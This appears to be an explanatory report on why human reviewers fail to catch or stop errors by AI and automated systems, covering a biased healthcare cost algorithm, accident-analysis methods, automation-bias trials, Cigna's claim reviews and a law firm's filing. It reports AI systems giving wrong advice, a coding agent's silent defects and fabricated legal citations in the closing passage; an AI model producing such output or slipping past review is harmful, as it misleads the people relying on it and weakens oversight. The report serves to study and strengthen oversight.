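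A programme gave patients with complex needs more support, but it was expensive and had few places. Developers trained an algorithm on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and used the predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile entered automatically, and doctors evaluated those between the 55th and 97th. Some groups of patients don't use all the essential care they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

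The loss was death or injury, and the hazard was that high-risk patients did not get into the programme. The resulting constraint was that the system must enrol high-risk patients.

For the second step, Walsh and Schulker drew a control structure with administrators and machine-learning engineers at the top, the algorithm and the doctors below them, and the patients at the bottom. Administrators approved or rejected the algorithm, and engineers trained it. The algorithm could enrol patients itself or refer them to doctors, who could also enrol them. Clinical data flowed back from the patients to the algorithm and the doctors. The third step gave these results:

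| Component | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved an algorithm that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on its performance in use |
| Engineers | Chose cost as the stand-in | They had limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure of need, and no feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
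| Doctors | Did not enrol those patients either | The algorithm assigned some patients automatically, the doctors trusted it, and they showed a similar bias |

The two thresholds help explain the doctors' role. If a patient's true need put her in the top 3% but she scored at the 80th percentile, a doctor would evaluate her and could still enrol her. If she scored below the 55th percentile, the algorithm would not refer her to a doctor. For these patients, the doctors' review failed at the first step of an effective check, because the case never reached a reviewer.

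Even the doctors who evaluated patients had little chance of discovering the bias. Researchers found it by comparing groups of patients with the same score, but each doctor saw one patient at a time. The doctors also did not know how the algorithm calculated its scores. If they had known that a low score could mean low past spending, they might have looked for patients who had been too poor or too far from a clinic to get treatment.

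In the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker considered several ways to give doctors the final decision. The algorithm could recommend patients to the doctor, provide only a score, point out risk factors, or audit decisions that doctors had already made. They concluded that these would work only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias. Two safeguards can fail together even when neither relies on the other's output. A doctor who never saw the score could still underestimate how sick the same patients are, for example by taking few past appointments as a sign of good health.

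Walsh and Schulker also found that administrators, engineers and doctors all lacked feedback about the algorithm's decisions. They suggested tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. If Black patients entered the programme with more conditions on average than white patients, that would show they had to be sicker to get in. They also proposed that the algorithm predict a measure of health, such as chronic conditions, instead of cost. Their other proposals were to publish anonymous results and involve medical experts and diverse panels in the algorithm's design.

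According to the analysis, the engineers chose cost partly because no better measure was available, yet it recommends counting chronic conditions instead. A full investigation would have to establish whether the engineers had that data at the time. If they did, their beliefs about cost explain more of the choice. *Unsafe at any AUC* supports that reading, reporting that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it.

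Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews with the doctors or engineers, so "trusted the model" is a plausible explanation that an investigator would still need to test, for example by comparing doctors' decisions with and without the score. Their analysis of the structure is more convincing because the thresholds and the choice of cost do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

### Patterns across 100 incidents

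Walsh and Schulker also looked for patterns in 100 cases from the AI Incident Database in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or a near miss. They sorted the cases into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, followed by loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits.

The first two losses occurred mostly with AI systems that move, such as vehicles, and a common hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. Some injuries involved medical decision support. Loss of freedom or income came mainly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the usual hazards were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit.

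None of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, since a human driver can also get too close to a pedestrian. Walsh and Schulker expect AI to have more effect on the unsafe control actions and the reasons for them. An investigator of human oversight most needs to understand those actions and reasons, which a count of losses and hazards does not show. Walsh and Schulker illustrated the full CAST procedure only with case 124.

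The cases also came from a database that depends on press coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes the criticism that this limits what the database can teach about implementation failures. Journalists are more likely to report a death than a reviewer's broken override button. The 100 cases can show which kinds of harm have occurred, but not how often each kind occurs.

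### Comparing eight methods on one crash

The AcciMap of the Tempe crash was part of a larger comparison. Stanton and colleagues wanted a method for a possible British agency to investigate road collisions, so they analysed the same crash in eight ways. They compared the methods on four sets of criteria:

- coverage of the six levels from equipment to government;
- coverage of seven principles of accident causation that Rasmussen had proposed, including interactions between factors, poor feedback between levels, and a gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice;
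- methodological quality, including reliability, validity and whether somebody else can audit the result;
- practicality, including training, time, ease of use and ease of interpretation.

The first two sets give scores that are easy to compare.

| Method | What the analyst produces | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Linked decisions and events at each level | 6 | 6 |
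| CAST | A control structure and an analysis of its controllers | 6 | 5 |
| EAST-BL | Networks of tasks, people and information, with the failures marked | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree analysis | A tree of causes that combine to produce the event | 4 | 5 |
| HFACS | Causes sorted into categories | 4 | 5 |
| STEP | A timeline with a row for each participant | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | A map of functions and how variations in them combine | 4 | 3 |
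| Bow-tie | Causes and consequences on either side of one event | 3 | 4 |

AcciMap tied with fault tree analysis for first on methodological quality and ranked first outright on practicality. Of the seven principles, it missed only gradual drift, because a static diagram does not show how practice changes over time. Stanton and colleagues recommended it for road collisions.

Their recommendation deserves some caution, partly because they rated the practical criteria themselves, using their expertise and their experience of the eight analyses. Rasmussen created AcciMap as well as the levels and the principles, and the authors acknowledged that its good score on the principles was unsurprising. However, the team did not simply choose its own method, since Stanton had helped to create EAST-BL. Most of the methods had little or no evidence of reliability or validity, including whether separate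 analysts would reach the same result.

The analyses are more informative than the rankings. The HFACS table for Tempe has 12 entries: three unsafe acts (two by the operator and one by the pedestrian), six preconditions, two entries on supervision and only one on the organisation. The table omits Arizona's decision to allow testing without an application because standard HFACS has no level for government, though some analysts have added one. The AcciMap and the CAST analysis both include the lack of regulation.

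The CAST analysis attributed the crash mainly to poor control and less to poor feedback. The NTSB's final report might have changed that conclusion. It found that supervisors seldom watched the cabin video, so Uber's managers lacked feedback about whether operators were watching the road. A different method would not have revealed this without the records.

### Does the Swiss cheese model miss how safeguards interact?

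HFACS and bow-tie diagrams share a weakness with the Swiss cheese model. They present safeguards or causes as separate items, but critics argue that many incidents result from how the parts of a system affect one another. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes this argument about AI, objecting that organisations multiply the small probabilities of separate failures and dismiss the resulting risk as negligible. That calculation is wrong when the safeguards depend on one another, as they do when two reviewers share a screen.

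Harm can also occur when every part works as its designers intended, a point Barrett and colleagues make about AI systems within larger control structures. The algorithm in case 124 predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to do. The harm came from combining that prediction with unequal access to care and a rule that enrolled people by score, so it is difficult to identify which safeguard failed.

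Safeguards can also weaken each other. A doctor may be less careful, for example, because he expects a nurse to check the list in the morning. A Swiss cheese diagram would show the nurse as an extra slice, but not her effect on the doctor's care. In a CAST analysis, the doctor's belief about the nurse would be part of his mental model, and the analyst would ask whether anyone had told him that her post was empty.

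This criticism applies more to the diagram than to Reason's argument, which traced many of the holes to earlier decisions by managers and designers. The military version of HFACS requires investigators to work out how causes relate before they assign any codes. But the finished list of codes omits those relationships, so someone who reads only "task saturation" and "insufficient staffing" cannot tell whether the shortage caused the overload.

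Simpler methods have practical advantages. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, considered CAST more effective than the usual analyses in healthcare but found that lack of time and knowledge hindered its use. Stanton and colleagues also note that a control structure takes effort to build and suits technical failures better than complicated human and organisational ones. A hospital with two days for an inquiry may learn more from a careful HFACS analysis than from an unfinished control structure.

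Codes also let an analyst count how often each cause appears across 200 reports, whereas 200 AcciMaps with freely worded boxes are hard to combine. Stanton and colleagues accepted that Britain could not afford an AcciMap for each of its roughly 1,700 road deaths a year, and proposed concentrating on major collisions and on types that keep recurring. Software may speed up coding. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small language model to assign HFACS categories to aviation accidents, because manual coding is slow to scale up and inconsistent. Fixed categories can also lead analysts to overlook a cause that has no code. HFACS has codes for a tired reviewer and a badly designed display, but none specifically for a reviewer who shares the bias of the system under review.

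AI incidents have so far received little analysis of either kind, and Sidhu and colleagues describe the field as nascent. They cite an early effort by Mylius (2024) that used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arranged those causes in fault trees. An organisation with many small incidents could combine the two approaches by coding every incident and using CAST only for recurring patterns. If the clinic coded 200 near misses and found an incomplete summary in 60, a CAST analysis of two or three of those cases could establish why nobody had told the vendor.

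## Why do reviewers miss errors that are in front of them?

The clinic's doctor could not have noticed the jaw ache, because the summary left it out. Suppose instead that the summary had read "nausea, tiredness, aching jaw" and he had still approved "routine". Saying that he overlooked the symptom would not explain why. Psychologists have several explanations for such misses, and an investigator can sometimes tell them apart because each predicts something different about the rest of his records.

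Most of these explanations are older than modern AI. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation, which *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, then ask that person to check that the machine is working. The person also keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little support. Checking takes skill because the person has to know what to look for, but they get little practice now that the machine does the job.

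### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias starts with the answer the system supplies. A doctor who sees "routine" before he reads the symptoms already has a conclusion, and he may only ask whether the symptoms fit it. Nausea and tiredness fit a stomach bug, so he stops there. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish following wrong advice, such as the "routine" rating, from cases where the system gives no warning, as with the clinic's word filter, and the person relies on its silence.

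A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave average scores of 84.9% to the group with error-free advice and 73.3% to the group with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

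Doctors could ignore the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger than 14 points. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the no-AI baseline.

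*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the drop was much steeper. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
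|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the second group wrong. Inexperienced people also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

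Some of these misses happen because nothing prompts the doctor to doubt the advice. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Part of the gain may have come from information about which recommendations were wrong, rather than from the prompt to doubt them, because the traffic-light ratings were based on those of three other language models that could detect some of the errors.

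It may not matter whether the advice is automated. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which doctors did about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice. The effect was the same whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. An investigator who finds that the clinic's doctor followed a wrong rating should therefore ask whether the doctor would have followed a wrong note from a nurse just as readily.

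The strongest evidence of automation bias is a record that the reviewer had the contrary facts open and still sided with the system. Notes that repeat the system's wording, including its mistake, also suggest automation bias. Comparing many notes is better than reading one. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale, so the effects seen in the laboratory do not appear in every clinic. However, the comparison would miss copying where the chatbot wrote what the doctor would have written anyway.

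### Checking less because the system is usually right

A reviewer may also miss an error because they never looked at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on this problem, known as complacency, and concluded that it happens when a person has several tasks at once. Manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and the person neglects the automated one because it seems to need no supervision. They also traced automation bias to attention, and found both problems in experts as well as novices.

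Checking less can be a sensible choice for an individual reviewer. Suppose a system decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 300 of them (0.3%) wrong. A reviewer who handles 140 cases a shift will have no errors to find on about two shifts out of three (0.997¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.66). If a careful check takes three minutes, the reviewer will spend an average of nearly 17 hours on checks for each error that turns up.

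Even a reviewer who checks everything has reason to defer to the system. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, the reviewer working alone is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 94,715 | 285 |
| Reviewer wrong | 4,985 | 15 |

The reviewer and the system disagree in 5,270 cases, and the system is right in about 95% of those. A reviewer who always kept their own answer would make 5,000 errors instead of the system's 300. Always deferring to the system is much better, but it leaves all 300 errors in place, including 285 in cases that the reviewer had judged correctly. An organisation could have 5,270 cases out of 100,000 checked again, but a reviewer who has no time to recheck them can only choose between their own answer and the system's.

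This kind of neglect appears in the log as unopened documents and decisions made too quickly for the length of the case. If trust in the system caused the neglect, the reviewer's checks should get shorter during a long run without visible errors and longer again after an error is discovered. The reviewer's other duties at the time also matter, because Parasuraman and Manzey's account depends on competing tasks.

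### Checking without finding the error

Some reviewers do check and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two contained a defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

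Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

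| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. Five people had proof of the defect on their screens but misread it. An investigator who asks only whether the reviewer "carried out a check" would get a yes for 65 of the 71 tasks.

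Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer who tells investigators "I was sure it was fine" may be sincere, but the statement is weak evidence that the check was adequate. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

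Time was a better clue to whether participants had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they looked. They also spent 62% of the time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. A reviewer who is reading carefully can therefore look idle in a log.

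Reviewers may become less attentive after a single correct result. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

More knowledgeable programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so someone who has supervised an AI system for years may still be unable to recognise its mistakes.

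### Long watches and rare errors

Attention tends to decline during a long, uneventful watch, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A person with nothing to respond to has to keep concentrating by effort alone, and their thoughts drift. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes French researchers who suspect that mind wandering is closely related to losing track of an automated system. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated the causal link.

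If fading attention explains a miss, the reviewer's catch rate should fall as the shift goes on. The investigator has to compare cases of similar difficulty, because a clinic's evening messages may be harder than its afternoon ones. Time pressure also builds towards the end of a shift. A long shift with a short queue helps to separate the two explanations, because attention could still fade without time pressure.

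Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. Someone who almost never finds one stops searching sooner and wants stronger evidence before objecting. In signal detection terms, their response bias shifts against objecting, even if they can still tell right outputs from wrong ones. They therefore raise few objections of any kind, including false alarms. If a reviewer misses errors but challenges many correct outputs, rarity is a poor explanation.

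This makes experimental results harder to apply to real reviewers. The planted errors affected half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, while a real reviewer may see one error in several hundred cases. Real reviewers could miss more errors than the participants did because the errors are rarer. But they may also be more careful when a real patient is involved. One participant in the coding experiment admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

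People also overlook things they were not asked to find. Shin cites a study in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 83% failed to report a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla. Many had looked straight at it. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. Eye-tracking data can therefore show that a reviewer looked at an error without proving that they noticed it.

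The most useful record for investigating this mechanism is the exact question on the approval screen. If the question in the clinic's software is "Is the summary accurate?", a doctor may check the summary against the message, find it accurate, and approve it without considering whether an aching jaw is urgent.

### Approving out of habit

When nearly every request should be approved, reviewers can start clicking "approve" by reflex. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a signal that keeps repeating without consequences. Software that asks permission for each small step seems likely to cause it, but there is little direct evidence of it in people who approve AI outputs.

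Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the person mostly typed "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. These are opinions and recollections, and neither source measured whether people read less as the prompts add up. Data from real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) do suggest that reflexive approval would let errors through, because users typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output.

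If reviewers approve requests out of habit, their response times should not depend on what the requests contain. A reviewer who takes 1.2 seconds to let an agent rename a file and 1.3 seconds to let it delete a database has probably not read either request. An investigator cannot tell from the times alone whether the reviewer had stopped noticing the prompts or had decided that reading them was not worth the effort. The interviewees described both. One knew that he was not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem", while another said that when she was busy she might not even realise she was not checking.

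### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also lose the ability to recognise an error, as Bainbridge's account predicts. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths. A 2025 Polish study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers, followed 19 doctors through 1,443 procedures without AI. Their detection rate was 28.4% before their clinics introduced the software and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

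A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The figures below show the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
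|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to the Polish result. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian doctors knew the AI phase was temporary.

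Early training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI detection later performed better on their own, although the study covered only six people. Given the colonoscopy studies as a whole, an investigator should test for skill loss rather than assume it because a reviewer has used AI for a long time.

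To test whether a reviewer has lost skill, investigators need results from work done without the system, ideally from before its introduction and from recent days when it was out of service. If the clinic's doctor rated 90% of urgent messages correctly in 2023 and 70% during an outage last month, he has plausibly lost skill. If he has never rated messages without the system, he may never have had the skill.

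### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Accident reports often use the word "complacency" for several of these mechanisms. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate measures against "automation complacency" as a contributing factor. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. Aerossurance wonders whether the word had become a convenient label.

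Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected that "complacency" only renames the outcome it is supposed to explain. If someone says a doctor missed the jaw ache because he was complacent, the evidence for his complacency is that he missed it. They called complacency a folk model, which substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. No observation can prove it wrong, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe. They wanted their field to infer less about states of mind and instead study the characteristics of people's performance.

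In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires. These measurements are separate from the person's performance, so a researcher could find that reviewers with high trust catch just as many errors as other reviewers, which would count against trust as an explanation for missed errors.

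That answers the objection that trust is a circular explanation, but complacency is not one of the three concepts. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review does more to defend complacency against this objection, because it ties complacency to competing tasks. If reviewers with no other tasks monitored a system just as poorly, that would seriously weaken their account.

The coding experiment gives some support to each side. Time on task distinguished caught defects from missed ones, while heart rate did not and gaze did not do so reliably. This favours Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to look at performance. But people's sense of their own thoroughness, which is a state of mind, was also somewhat informative. Their objection usually matters more in an accident investigation, because nobody measured the reviewer's trust or workload before the incident.

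In the Tempe crash, cabin video and streaming data showed that the operator was looking down, so investigators did not have to infer this from the collision. But even records this good did not show whether she looked down because she trusted the car or because she wanted to watch the programme. The evidence therefore supports a finding that she was distracted by her phone, but calling her complacent would be a guess about the reason.

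Investigators can often find a more specific description than "complacency". After a near miss at Bessacarr in northern England in 2015, a team of track workers agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back along the line that morning with trains running, without incident, so they did it again after lunch. Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist whose work Aerossurance summarises, suggests asking whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. Unlike the word "complacency", the answer would help investigators decide what to ask next.

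### Evidence beyond the missed error

An investigator should therefore name a mechanism only if there is evidence for it beyond the missed error. Suppose the clinic's log shows that the doctor opened the full message for 30 of his first 40 cases that evening and for 3 of his last 40. That decline fits fading attention or time pressure better than automation bias. If he kept opening messages to the end of equally long shifts with short queues, time pressure is the better explanation, and the investigator should find out who decided how many cases he had to approve.

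Investigators can also test for automation bias by giving the patient's message to 20 doctors who have not heard about the case and showing ten of them the rating "routine" beside it. If eight of the ten who see only the message call it urgent, but only three of the ten who also see the rating do, the rating probably influences doctors' judgment. This result would not prove that the rating influenced the doctor in this case.

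Often the records will not show why a reviewer missed an error. If a doctor approved an AI system's rating despite a symptom on the screen, the report can state those facts and say that the reason is unknown. That gives the clinic less to act on than a definite explanation would. But if the clinic assumes the doctor was complacent and reminds him to be careful, it may never find out that he had forgotten how heart attacks present in women.

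## Why can a reviewer be unable to stop a system even after noticing a problem?

Suppose the clinic's doctor had seen the jaw ache in the summary, suspected a heart attack and tried to change the rating. If the change needs a senior colleague's approval, and that colleague has gone home, the patient still gets an appointment for the following week. Telling the doctor to pay closer attention would not help, because he had already noticed the problem. This is nominal oversight, because the doctor reviews the rating but cannot change it on his own.

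Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and distinguish a reviewer's presence from a reviewer's power. Presence is easy to prove because the log has a name beside every decision. To establish power, an investigator has to find out whether the reviewer had the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Kasneci and Kasneci propose three measures that would help: the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the rate at which reviewers override or escalate. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common fictional oversight is or specify how low a figure must be to count as a warning.

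Review times and override rates can mislead on their own, because fast approvals and rare overrides may just mean the system is usually right. Investigators therefore also look for the decision that removed the reviewer's power to stop the system, and for the document that records that decision.

### How reviewers lose their power

A staffing plan can show that proper review was impossible from the start. If the clinic's rota gives the doctor four hours for the evening queue but books patients into three of them, he has one hour for 140 ratings, or about 26 seconds each. The business case for buying the system may be even more revealing, because it often includes an estimate of how much staff time the clinic expected to save. Scorecards show what managers measure. If they count cases cleared but not errors caught, a doctor who slows down to check messages will have worse monthly scores.

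A reviewer may also be unable to see the underlying evidence. To test this, the investigator should log in with a reviewer's account, since an administrator's account may open files that the reviewer's cannot. Sometimes people could not interpret the evidence even with full access. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from pixel patterns that people cannot see, then asks a clinician to verify the result. An investigator could identify this problem from the validation study if it compared the system's results with later biopsies but never tested whether clinicians could tell the right results from the wrong ones.

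User permissions show who may override the system, but not whether an override lasts. The investigator can check this by tracing what happened to past overrides. If doctors changed 40 ratings last year and a manager changed 31 of them back, the doctors had little authority in practice. Delay has the same effect. If an override needs a second signature that takes three hours on average, it comes too late for a patient who needs a call within minutes.

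Penalties for disagreeing with a system rarely appear in a policy, although some managers in Poland's employment service did forbid overrides outright. An investigator can use disciplinary files to compare how managers treated reviewers after wrong overrides and after wrong approvals. Htin writes that social workers who use predictive algorithms are blamed for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The software can also penalize disagreement by making it slower. If approving takes one click and overriding takes a five-minute form, the clinic's doctor spends as long on each override as he has for about a dozen other ratings. An investigator can measure this difference by timing both actions.

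Investigators can find unclear ownership most easily by asking people separately who could have stopped the system at the time. The vendor may name the clinic, the clinic's manager may name the medical director, and the director may name the vendor. Contracts and job descriptions show whether anyone had the duty in writing. It also helps to measure the time between the first complaint about a fault and the first decision by somebody able to fix it. If a doctor reported clipped summaries in March and departments were still passing the complaint around in September, nobody was responsible for fixing the problem.

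### Cigna's claims reviews

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", on claims for common, fairly inexpensive tests and treatments. Software checks whether Cigna considers the treatment on each claim necessary for the patient's diagnosis. It approves the claims that match and sends the rest to medical directors, who are doctors employed by Cigna to sign off on the denials. Cigna describes this as simple sorting that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI oversight because the doctors would have been in the same position if a more sophisticated system had picked out the claims.

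In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Each month, the medical directors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared cases in PxDx, Cigna's claim-review system.

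Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) complained of media misrepresentations and described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company also said that a doctor reviewed each mismatched claim individually, that doctors were sent no more than 50 claims at a time, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of its claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

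Without settling that dispute, an investigator can still estimate the most time a doctor could have spent on each claim. One medical director's scorecard listed 121,000 denials for January and February 2022. A doctor who worked only on those claims, eight hours a day for 40 days, would have had 9.5 seconds for each. This limit assumes that the scorecard counted denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Two other medical directors had more than 80,000 and 63,000 in two months, so the speed was not unique to one person.

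A 2014 company presentation suggests Cigna planned for quick reviews. In it, Cigna estimated that adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. At that price, the extra reviews would have cost more than they saved. These figures don't show that the denials were wrong, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

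More time might not have changed every result. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though his own doctor had used the test to discover that he was deficient. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor evidently had information about his history and still refused, so the obstacle may have been Cigna's rule about what counts as necessary.

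Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023, arguing that a doctor should have judged each insurance claim individually. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their legal claim for the unpaid benefits. Courthouse News reported that he also removed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not assessed their insurance claims. He let the other three pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests or had violated California's unfair competition law. The ruling did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

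By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request for a class action by 29 October. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. If the documents include time-stamped records of each batch and of what the doctors' screens displayed, those records could settle how long the doctors took and what they could see.

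### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, after opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner had pointed out inaccurate citations and other errors, the firm apologised for them in a letter to the judge. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) said that some of the errors were AI "hallucinations", which it defined as fabricated citations, misquoted authorities and non-existent sources.

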